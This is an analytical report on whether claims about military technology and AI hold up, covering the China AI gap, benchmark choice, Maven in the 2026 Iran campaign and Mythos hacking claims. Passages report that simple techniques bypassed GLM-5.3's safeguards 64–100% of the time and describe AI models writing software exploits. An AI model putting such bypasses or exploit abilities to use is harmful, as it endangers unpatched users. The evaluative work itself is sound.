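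Some of the promises came true later. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits DARPA's vehicle with the next major advance in driving outdoors without a human. Carnegie Mellon kept working on its own, cheaper vehicles, one of which eventually drove at 62 miles an hour on a highway. It used neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of modern AI. The initiative's planners had largely discounted them. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. The robot scout's cancellation therefore did not show that the idea was foolish, though an official in 1983 would have been wrong to plan a battle around one arriving by 1993.

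### How typical are the failures?

These cases are well known partly because they went wrong. A fair sample would include programmes that looked doubtful and succeeded, such as the Global Positioning System (GPS). In 1979 congressional auditors called GPS a programme with many uncertainties. The Pentagon soon cut its budget and reduced the planned number of satellites from 24 to 18, but later restored the larger number. GPS cost more and took longer than its sponsors had said, and it wasn't fully operational until 1995, 17 years after the first launch. It has since become essential to armies, airlines and phone users.

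GPS also fixed a weakness in the Tomahawk, one of the oversold weapons of the Gulf War. The missile had navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps, which worked badly over flat desert. GAO reports that the Navy later added GPS, so planners no longer had to route the missile over recognisable terrain, although some experts worried that an enemy could jam the signal. Cancelling GPS because of the 1979 audit would have meant losing benefits worth far more than the extra cost.

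Figures for all major programmes give a better idea of what is normal. In 2008 the congressional auditors examined 95 of them. The programmes' total cost had grown by 26% since the first full estimates and their research and development costs by 40%, and they were running an average of 21 months late. Judging by these figures, first estimates are usually too low, but most programmes end up much closer to them than Future Combat Systems did.

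The averages leave out many programmes that the Pentagon had already cancelled, which makes the record look better. They include the cost of buying more units than planned, which can make it look worse. They also provide little information about whether a weapon works, so a programme could finish on time and on budget and still produce a weapon that disappoints the soldiers who use it. An average overrun of 26% also doesn't show that anyone lied, given the optimizer's curse.

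Research agencies should fail more often than programmes that are close to production. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail at about 85% of what it attempts. At that rate, three of 20 projects would succeed, and one success as valuable as the ARPANET, the DARPA network that led to the internet, could easily justify the money spent on the 17 failures. The same failure rate would be disastrous for an army that had already ordered all 20 systems.

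### False claims, changed needs and honest risk

The Gulf War figures are the clearest case of misleading claims because the people who made them were reporting past events, such as whether an F-117 had released its bomb, rather than making predictions. Poor records may explain some of the errors, but someone still chose to publish the rate at which missiles launched successfully instead of the rate at which they hit their targets.

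Strategic Computing is harder to judge. Kahn thought it unrealistic to fix a research programme's endpoint in advance. He gave Cooper a timetable only under pressure, and on condition that the plan carry no author's name. That looks like strategic misrepresentation, at least by Kahn, who agreed to dates he didn't believe in. Yet Cooper seems to have believed that ambitious products would pull the research forward, as they had when he worked at NASA. Roland and Shiman suspect that the programme was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", but they also think it spent its money about as well as any government research programme. The research was probably worth paying for, even though the timetable was not believable.

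Changing needs were part of the problem with Future Combat Systems. The Army designed it for fast wars against other armies, then spent years fighting insurgents who buried bombs in roads. But the Army had also started full development before it knew whether the main technologies would work, which the change in needs doesn't explain. The trouble with the Microsoft headset was that officials had never settled what would count as good enough, so neither the company nor the Army could say for certain whether a prototype had failed.

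Sometimes a technology works but the plan for using it is impractical. The airborne laser was a weapon carried in a modified Boeing 747, meant to destroy missiles just after launch. Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the air force, suggested that it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. It shot down a test missile in February 2010, but the Pentagon mothballed it the following year. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts Defense Secretary Robert Gates's objection that a working force would need a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace. An officer could have found that flaw by asking where the aircraft would fly, but more laser tests would not have revealed it.

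The railgun is the best example of a risk taken honestly. Its promoters used extravagant language, but the gun did fire at the speeds they described, and engineers had to fire it to learn how quickly a barrel wore out. The Navy spent an average of about $33 million a year on the work and stopped before ordering a fleet of ships that depended on the barrels lasting.

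## Is the claimed AI gap with China measured or asserted?

When the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, several American companies responded with a list of requests alongside warnings about a contest with China. The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes both in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

| Company | On the contest | Among its requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of a "patchwork" of AI rules; classified intelligence about threats |
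| Google | The country is in a "global AI competition" that policy will decide | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is advancing its efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems" | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment; action on energy supply; federal agencies able to assess powerful models quickly |

None of the companies says in these passages that China is ahead or puts a figure on the American lead. OpenAI's warning is about what the Communist Party wants, not what Chinese labs can do. Google and OpenAI wanted relief from state laws, and that relief would save them money whether or not China was close behind. Anthropic asked for government assessors, who could make it easier to check labs' claims, including Anthropic's.

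Politicians made similar arguments. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. Representative Gary Palmer told a House hearing that the United States was in "an arms race with China". Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included an earlier version of the argument, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

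The retired general Jack Shanahan has warned that AI could repeat the errors of the bomber and missile gaps. American testers can examine many of the best Chinese models directly, because Chinese companies publish them with open weights that anyone can download and run. This gives today's officials a large advantage over those of the 1950s, who could not examine Soviet missiles.

### How many months behind are Chinese models?

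*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open model's score on a general index of AI performance and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

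The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It had reached 93 days 29 days later, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. A speaker can therefore quote two months to alarm an official or three months to reassure the same official.

The lag of open models is also a poor measure of China's lag, because it leaves out Chinese models with private weights and includes American open models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, or about three months behind Kimi. So on this index, China trails the United States by about three months overall but leads it by about three months in open models.

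Other testers use the same look-back method with different tests. The research group Epoch AI used its own general index and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry assessed the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai).

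The US and British governments have also run tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates each model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Gaining 400 points would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 91%. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

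| Tester | Open model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
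| Epoch AI | Open models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

Epoch's figures suggest that China is further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Part of the difference comes from the dates used to measure the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the 6–7 months back from October, about two months after Zhipu launched GLM-5.3. At launch the lag was probably four or five months, close to what the two governments found for GLM-5.2.

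AISI also found that the hacking lag, which was 6–10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. It cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the large jump the best closed models made in April 2026. Its simulated networks had no active defenders. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the results may slightly underestimate them.

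When a lag is shrinking, people are tempted to project when it will close. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that each can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

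A similar forecast has already failed. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to one general index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, using a related index from the same firm. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that "China will assuredly catch us in AI" reaches more people than a complicated answer because it is a simple story.

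### The choice of test

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had "rocked the internet" by matching the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Trump administration was then debating how to release Anthropic's newest models, so an official who believed the comparison could have concluded that delaying them was pointless. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. About two weeks later, CAISI published these percentage scores.

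| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (public) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Turning a browser flaw into an attack (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

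A free Chinese model beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a 58-question mathematics test, and a speaker could truthfully tell a committee so. But the difference was fewer than two questions, well within the margin of error, and the test was too easy for all three models to show which is better. On the program-rewriting test, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high.

CAISI also keeps the questions on that last test private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its scores then overstate what it can do with new ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on the public ones but 8–10 months on the private ones. Leaked questions can't be the whole explanation, since the browser test is public and also shows a wide gap because it is much harder than the mathematics.

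CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so its methods deserve close scrutiny. It reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks to check that it was running the model properly. For the capability tests, it turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so their scores reflect the most those models can do, which is somewhat more than ordinary customers get.

Chinese companies also have reasons to exaggerate. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 outperformed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of finding software flaws, though it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular got the model to complete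 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models. An American lab that wants to alarm Congress can quote Zhipu's marketing, much as CIA analysts once took Khrushchev's boasts about missiles as fact.

### Counting chips

AI companies need specialised chips to train models and run them for users, so computing power is another common measure of the race. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated from the heat those units could remove that four buildings had a power capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of the buildings appeared to be running.

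Estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month gap between sale and use, suggested that those three buildings held about 113,000 chips. After adjusting for the chips' speed, Cottier and Bye put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, the interval for that share is about 3% to 12%.

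The comparison is between two sites, and Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparisons of whole countries or companies give quite different ratios. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

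The American lead is much smaller when measured by the electrical capacity of data centres. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) find 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, or about 2.3 to 1. They work for a firm that sells such data, and they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Their count covers all kinds of data centres, including many without AI chips. China leads in electricity supply, the subject of Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026).

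Counts of chips inside China also leave out the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), China has remote access this year to foreign cloud computers equal to about a million H100s, which is more than twelve Horingers. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

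Nobody can convert these ratios into a lead measured in months. Chinese labs have stayed within a few months of the best public models despite having far fewer chips. The chip shortage may do more to limit how many users they can serve, how many agents they can run at once, and how large a model they can train next.

### What the measurements leave out

Labs keep some of their best work private. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. The American labs used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026, so their true lead could be longer than 93 days. Chinese labs may be holding models back too, and outsiders can't measure the gap between unreleased models.

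Price can matter as much as ability. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28 at advertised prices. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts might prefer the weaker model. Popularity is a separate measure. Everlyn and colleagues report 345 million monthly users for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, but that figure is weak evidence of how well Chinese factories or ministries use AI.

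None of these figures covers military use, which depends on how quickly each country's forces adopt new models. Suppose American models are three months ahead, but American forces take nine months to approve and install a new one and Chinese forces take four. American forces would then be using AI nine months behind the best available, and Chinese forces AI seven months behind. If the Pentagon met its 30-day deadline, American forces would instead be six months ahead of Chinese forces. This is a serious argument for the deadline, but it assumes that newer models work better in the field, which the Pentagon would have to test.

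An official who hears that China is "three months behind" needs to know in what, on which test, and as of what date. A claim without these details is an assertion, even if it is based on a real measurement.

### Do race claims block regulation?

Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the AI race with China as a reason to drop safety rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it depends on three assumptions: that moving faster creates a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that racing without rules makes a country safer.

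Abiri rejects all three. He answers the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules gets only a brief advantage. The more recent measurements mostly support him, since they put the lag at months rather than years. But a lead can last even if rivals soon match each model, because the leader keeps releasing better ones. Dborin's average for the lag stayed at just under five months while both sides improved.

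Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker. He argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. We may learn little about the effects of AI testing rules from studies of car exhaust rules.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, though he has to infer motives from public statements. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, which commentators saw as an effort to help Chinese companies compete. But China kept security assessments, content rules and a requirement to register algorithms, so an American lobbyist who suggests that Chinese labs face no regulation is wrong.

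The main reply to Abiri is that a lead of a few months can matter a great deal, even if some people exaggerate it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give an example from Anthropic, their employer. The company restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind, arrived a little over four months after Mythos Preview. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

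Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains if governments come to distrust open models. But Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. The danger to unpatched computers is real even though China is behind, because a model can do this without being the best in the world.

This reply supports the companies' requests for sharing intelligence about threats, early access for defenders and funding for government testers. It is a much weaker argument for overriding state laws, unless those laws would use up a large part of the lead.

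How much a state rule would shrink the US lead over China depends on the kind of delay it causes. If a rule held back every release by two weeks for testing but did not slow research, a three-month lead would shrink once, to about two and a half months. If a rule slowed all research by 10% and Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would shrink by about three days every month and disappear in two and a half years. In the passages that Abiri quotes, the companies call state rules burdensome and warn that they could undermine American leadership, but they do not estimate how many months of the lead would be lost.

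## How has military AI performed against what was promised?

The Iran war of 2026 was a chance to find out whether Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, helps in combat. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that "the question now is not whether it works". His office is responsible for Maven, and he was asking Congress to support a large expansion of military AI.

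Project Maven began in 2017, when analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video for rare signs of a threat. Its engineers wanted AI to alert the analysts when something of interest appeared. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built later, combines video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. It can suggest targets and weapons, and staff use it to plan strikes. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses it.

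### How fast is Maven?

Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". A cut from two days to ten seconds would be roughly a 17,000-fold improvement, while a cut from two weeks to four hours would be an 84-fold one. Both claims could be true if they describe different steps, since software may assemble a file in seconds while commanders take hours to agree on a strike. But Stanley did not define the steps or give start and finish times, so the subcommittee could not check either claim.

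*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Steckler, 2026), repeats more specific figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs its own branch of Maven. Those figures look different when compared with the number of targets that American forces struck in Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day air campaign against Iran. The number of targets struck in the later weeks comes from a think tank's count in Al-Monitor (2026).

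| Measure | Targets a day |
|---|---|
| Processed before computer vision (agency official) | Fewer than 100 |
| Processed with computer vision (agency official) | 1,000 |
| Processed after Maven added Claude (agency official) | 5,000 |
| Struck in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 |
| Struck after three weeks | 300–500 |
| Struck on average over 38 days | About 340 |

If staff could process 5,000 targets a day, about 15 times as many as the forces struck on an average day, something else must have limited the number of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or of targets worth hitting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that by July the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, was reporting that the target list was mostly exhausted.

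Steckler, a former Army aviation officer with no product to sell, accepts that AI significantly increased the speed and scale of the strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts their opening pace at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison can't isolate Maven's contribution, because American weapons, communications and war plans also changed in the 23 years between the two campaigns.

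The Pentagon has published more about how much its staff used Maven than about what they achieved with it. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use rose by 89% from one month to the next during the campaign. Use peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. When Breaking Defense asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran. It may have had good reasons for secrecy in wartime, but token counts alone don't show that Maven was useful, because they would also rise if staff kept repeating failed requests.

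### What Claude did in Operation Epic Fury

Maven originally relied on computer vision, which finds objects in images. By the time of the war it also included Anthropic's language model, Claude, even though the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company over limits on Claude's use. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

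Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role. He reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents, that other parts of Maven suggested and ranked targets, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Central Command already had a list of fixed sites in Iran that the United States had compiled over decades. Software that moves one of those sites to the top of the day's schedule is prioritising a known target rather than finding a new one. A legislator who hears that AI "generated 1,000 targets in a day" could easily assume that all 1,000 were new, but neither account gives the number that were.

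Stanley told Congress that the campaign was "proving the power and scope" of this kind of warfare. Six months later, O'Connor reported, Iran was still attacking American forces and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Steckler makes a similar point by recalling Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs turned out to be a very poor measure of success.

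This criticism applies more to the people who chose the strategy than to the software. If the software gives planners the military sites they ask for, it has worked, even if bombing those sites does not end the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed. But Stanley presented the campaign as proof of Maven's value, and so far the campaign has shown only that staff using Maven can organise a great many strikes quickly.

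### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor says 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that Central Command had relied on old target data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

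Critics quickly blamed AI, but Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They said analysts would have selected the compound around the school as a target in advance. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The Decoder reports that the military also overlooked a note identifying one of its targets as a school. O'Connor cites news reports that blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

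These accounts are compatible. People can put a mistake into a database, and a system that speeds up strikes can leave less time to find it. Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty at all times and each target needs one reviewer. Each reviewer would have about 29 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than six at 5,000. The real reviewers may have had longer, since reviewers normally check planned targets a day or two before a strike.

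Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search turned up the school. Software could also help keep no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack, up to date. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers, which staff can rarely work through by hand in time. Companies that sell such tools make part of this case. The benefit is plausible, but American forces had AI in February and the school was still on the target list. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and therefore don't get them.

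Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published the findings, so the public could not tell whether Maven made the error more likely, less likely or neither.

### What Maven did before the Iran war

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, is the only independent study cited here of Maven's effect on civilians. It examined American strikes in Somalia during Maven's first years, beginning with its arrival there in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it.

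That increase seriously weakens the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven was the cause. The military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, and comparing the years before and after Maven arrived can't separate the software's effect from changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them.

Shabibi also describes a case from the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software still did what its designers had promised by spotting the vehicle, but it could not identify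 the people inside.

### Why a new viewing angle fooled a target finder

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson's estimate that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The program still reported 90% confidence in its choices. Simpson called it "confidently wrong", according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*.

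An image-recognition program learns which patterns of pixels usually go with each label in its training images. From the side, a missile on its launcher might have a raised nose, visible wheels and a long shadow. From above, the wheels are hidden, the nose no longer stands out, and the vehicle may look like a plain rectangle. A person who knows what a missile launcher is can work out how it should look from above, but a program trained only on side views will find few of the patterns it learned in the overhead image.

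The program's confidence can stay high on unfamiliar images because the percentage does not measure how familiar an image is. In a common design, the program scores each possible label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two labels, a lead of 2.2 points becomes 1 / (1 + e^−2.2), or 90%, even if the image is unlike anything in the training set. If the program's confidence had been accurate, about 90 of every 100 such answers would have been right, instead of about 25. An officer who ignored every answer below 80% confidence would still have acted on most of the errors.

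The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so its results don't show which change hurt performance most. It also involved only one experimental program, and a headline such as Fudzilla's *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021) went far beyond what Simpson said.

Newer systems are better, though the weakness remains. According to Steckler, current vision models detect familiar categories of military equipment reasonably well. But the best detectors that fit on a drone perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, because a drone can carry only limited computing power. Developers are trying to combine vision with language-based reasoning, which might help a drone tell a working tank from a wrecked one. Steckler finds that these systems remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

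### Attack plans and drones

In July 2025 the Air Force tested AI on a different task, planning attacks on a list of targets with only the aircraft and weapons available. Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the software produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some would not have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that officials raved about the results of this test series, even though the software could propose bad or nonsensical options.

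The time such software saves depends on how long people take to check its plans. Suppose that a staff needs 400 minutes to write one workable plan and the software needs one minute, but each of its plans takes an hour to check and half of them fail. On average, the software must write two plans, and the staff must check both, to find one that works, which takes 122 minutes in total. The software is then about three times as fast as the staff, a useful gain but far less than 400 times. The advantage would be larger if checking took less time or if the staff's own plans sometimes failed.

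Promises about autonomous drones have been even bolder. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, has argued that an arsenal of AI weapons could prevent a third world war. In Ukraine, according to Steckler, both sides use millions of drones a year, but most are only as good as their human pilots. AI improves some drones' chances of completing a mission, but instead of relying on it, many units have connected drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam.

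Jamming is also the best argument for autonomy, since a drone that navigates and decides for itself needs no radio link. But the autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made errors, were hard to repair, and failed against fairly basic jamming, according to the Brennan Center, which relies on reporting from April 2024. Engineers may have fixed some of those faults since then, but in Steckler's interviews, published in August 2026, Ukrainian and American experts still described drone autonomy as limited.

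The Pentagon's January strategy called for first demonstrations of its leading AI projects by July. Those demonstrations could have provided newer evidence, but Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed the deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status.

### Less dramatic uses

AI should do best where conditions change little and the right answer soon becomes known. If a program predicts that a pump will fail within 50 flying hours, mechanics can find out whether it was right. Missile warning has some of the same advantages, because test launches provide sensor data known to come from rockets. Recognising an enemy radar is harder, since the enemy can change the signal.

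There is little public evidence that AI has succeeded in military maintenance and logistics, and much of it comes from sponsors. The Brennan Center's statement that AI "may also prove useful" for predicting repairs and organising supplies is a forecast. Stanley's testimony describes a registry that coordinates weapons, training and logistics for Ukraine, and a planning tool for supplying forces in the Pacific, but it gives no figures for time saved or shortages avoided. These tools may still work well. He also reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, has 1.2 million users and that his office has trained more than 30,000 people. At most a small minority of users have had that training, even though misuse of a general-purpose chatbot is largely a training problem.

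### Should AI have to meet a safety standard or beat a tired human?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that general-purpose models fall short of the standards that militaries apply to other dangerous equipment. Under traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then identify the hazards of a specific use and show that the system stays within that limit. The Pentagon's standard, MIL-STD-882, requires developers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI labs have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but dropped the requirements behind them, and that established safety principles would rule out many AI systems for military use.

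Under the traditional approach, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. A team with 30 days to approve a model would have to run 1,000 trials a day. At the same confidence level, a perfect score on a 1,000-question benchmark supports only a claim of less than about three failures in 1,000. The trials must also resemble the intended use, and a new version of the model may need new trials.

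Supporters of military AI reply that armies have never held people to this standard. The analysts whom Maven was meant to help were watching video for 16 hours a day, and Stanley says they switched between eight disconnected screens. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* used no AI when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed human error. Human analysts also overlooked the school in Minab. On this view, a tool that makes fewer mistakes than tired people with old software saves lives even if it fails a formal standard, and keeping it out of service also does harm. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that extreme scepticism could give an advantage to less scrupulous competitors.

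Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This matters when people rely on a second opinion. If two analysts each miss 10% of threats and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. Two copies of a model that misses 10% would probably miss the same threats. A model could therefore outperform the average analyst and still be a poor replacement for a team.

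That is an argument against replacing people and for combining them with machines, which is what Stanley says he wants. He told a conference in May that humans and machines both make mistakes, and that a human who applies context and legal judgement to the machine's work could "drastically reduce the errors". He may be right if the human checks the machine's work. Suppose a model gets 10% of targets wrong and an attentive analyst catches 90% of those errors. Then 1% of targets remain wrong. If the analyst accepts half of the model's answers without looking, 5.5% remain wrong. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models encourage this kind of deference because they write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

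Comparing AI with tired humans is a fair way to decide whether to use a tool, but both need to be measured on the same task. Stanley says AI is "often more accurate" than an analyst working alone, but gives no error rates for Maven, the analysts, or the two together. The Pentagon could measure all three by testing them on old drone footage with known answers, including tests of analysts near the end of a 16-hour shift.

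## Were the warnings about Claude Mythos overstated?

Outsiders know far more about the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than about Maven's. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. By mid-June, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested it, Reuters had asked security specialists about it, and Epoch AI had reviewed the public evidence. Together, these sources supported some of the warnings much more strongly than others.

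### What Anthropic claimed in April

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also said that other developers would soon have similar models, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could fix their software first. The announcement also gave the price they would pay afterwards.

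Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They asked the model to exploit flaws in an older version of Firefox, and it produced 181 working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had produced two in several hundred attempts. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

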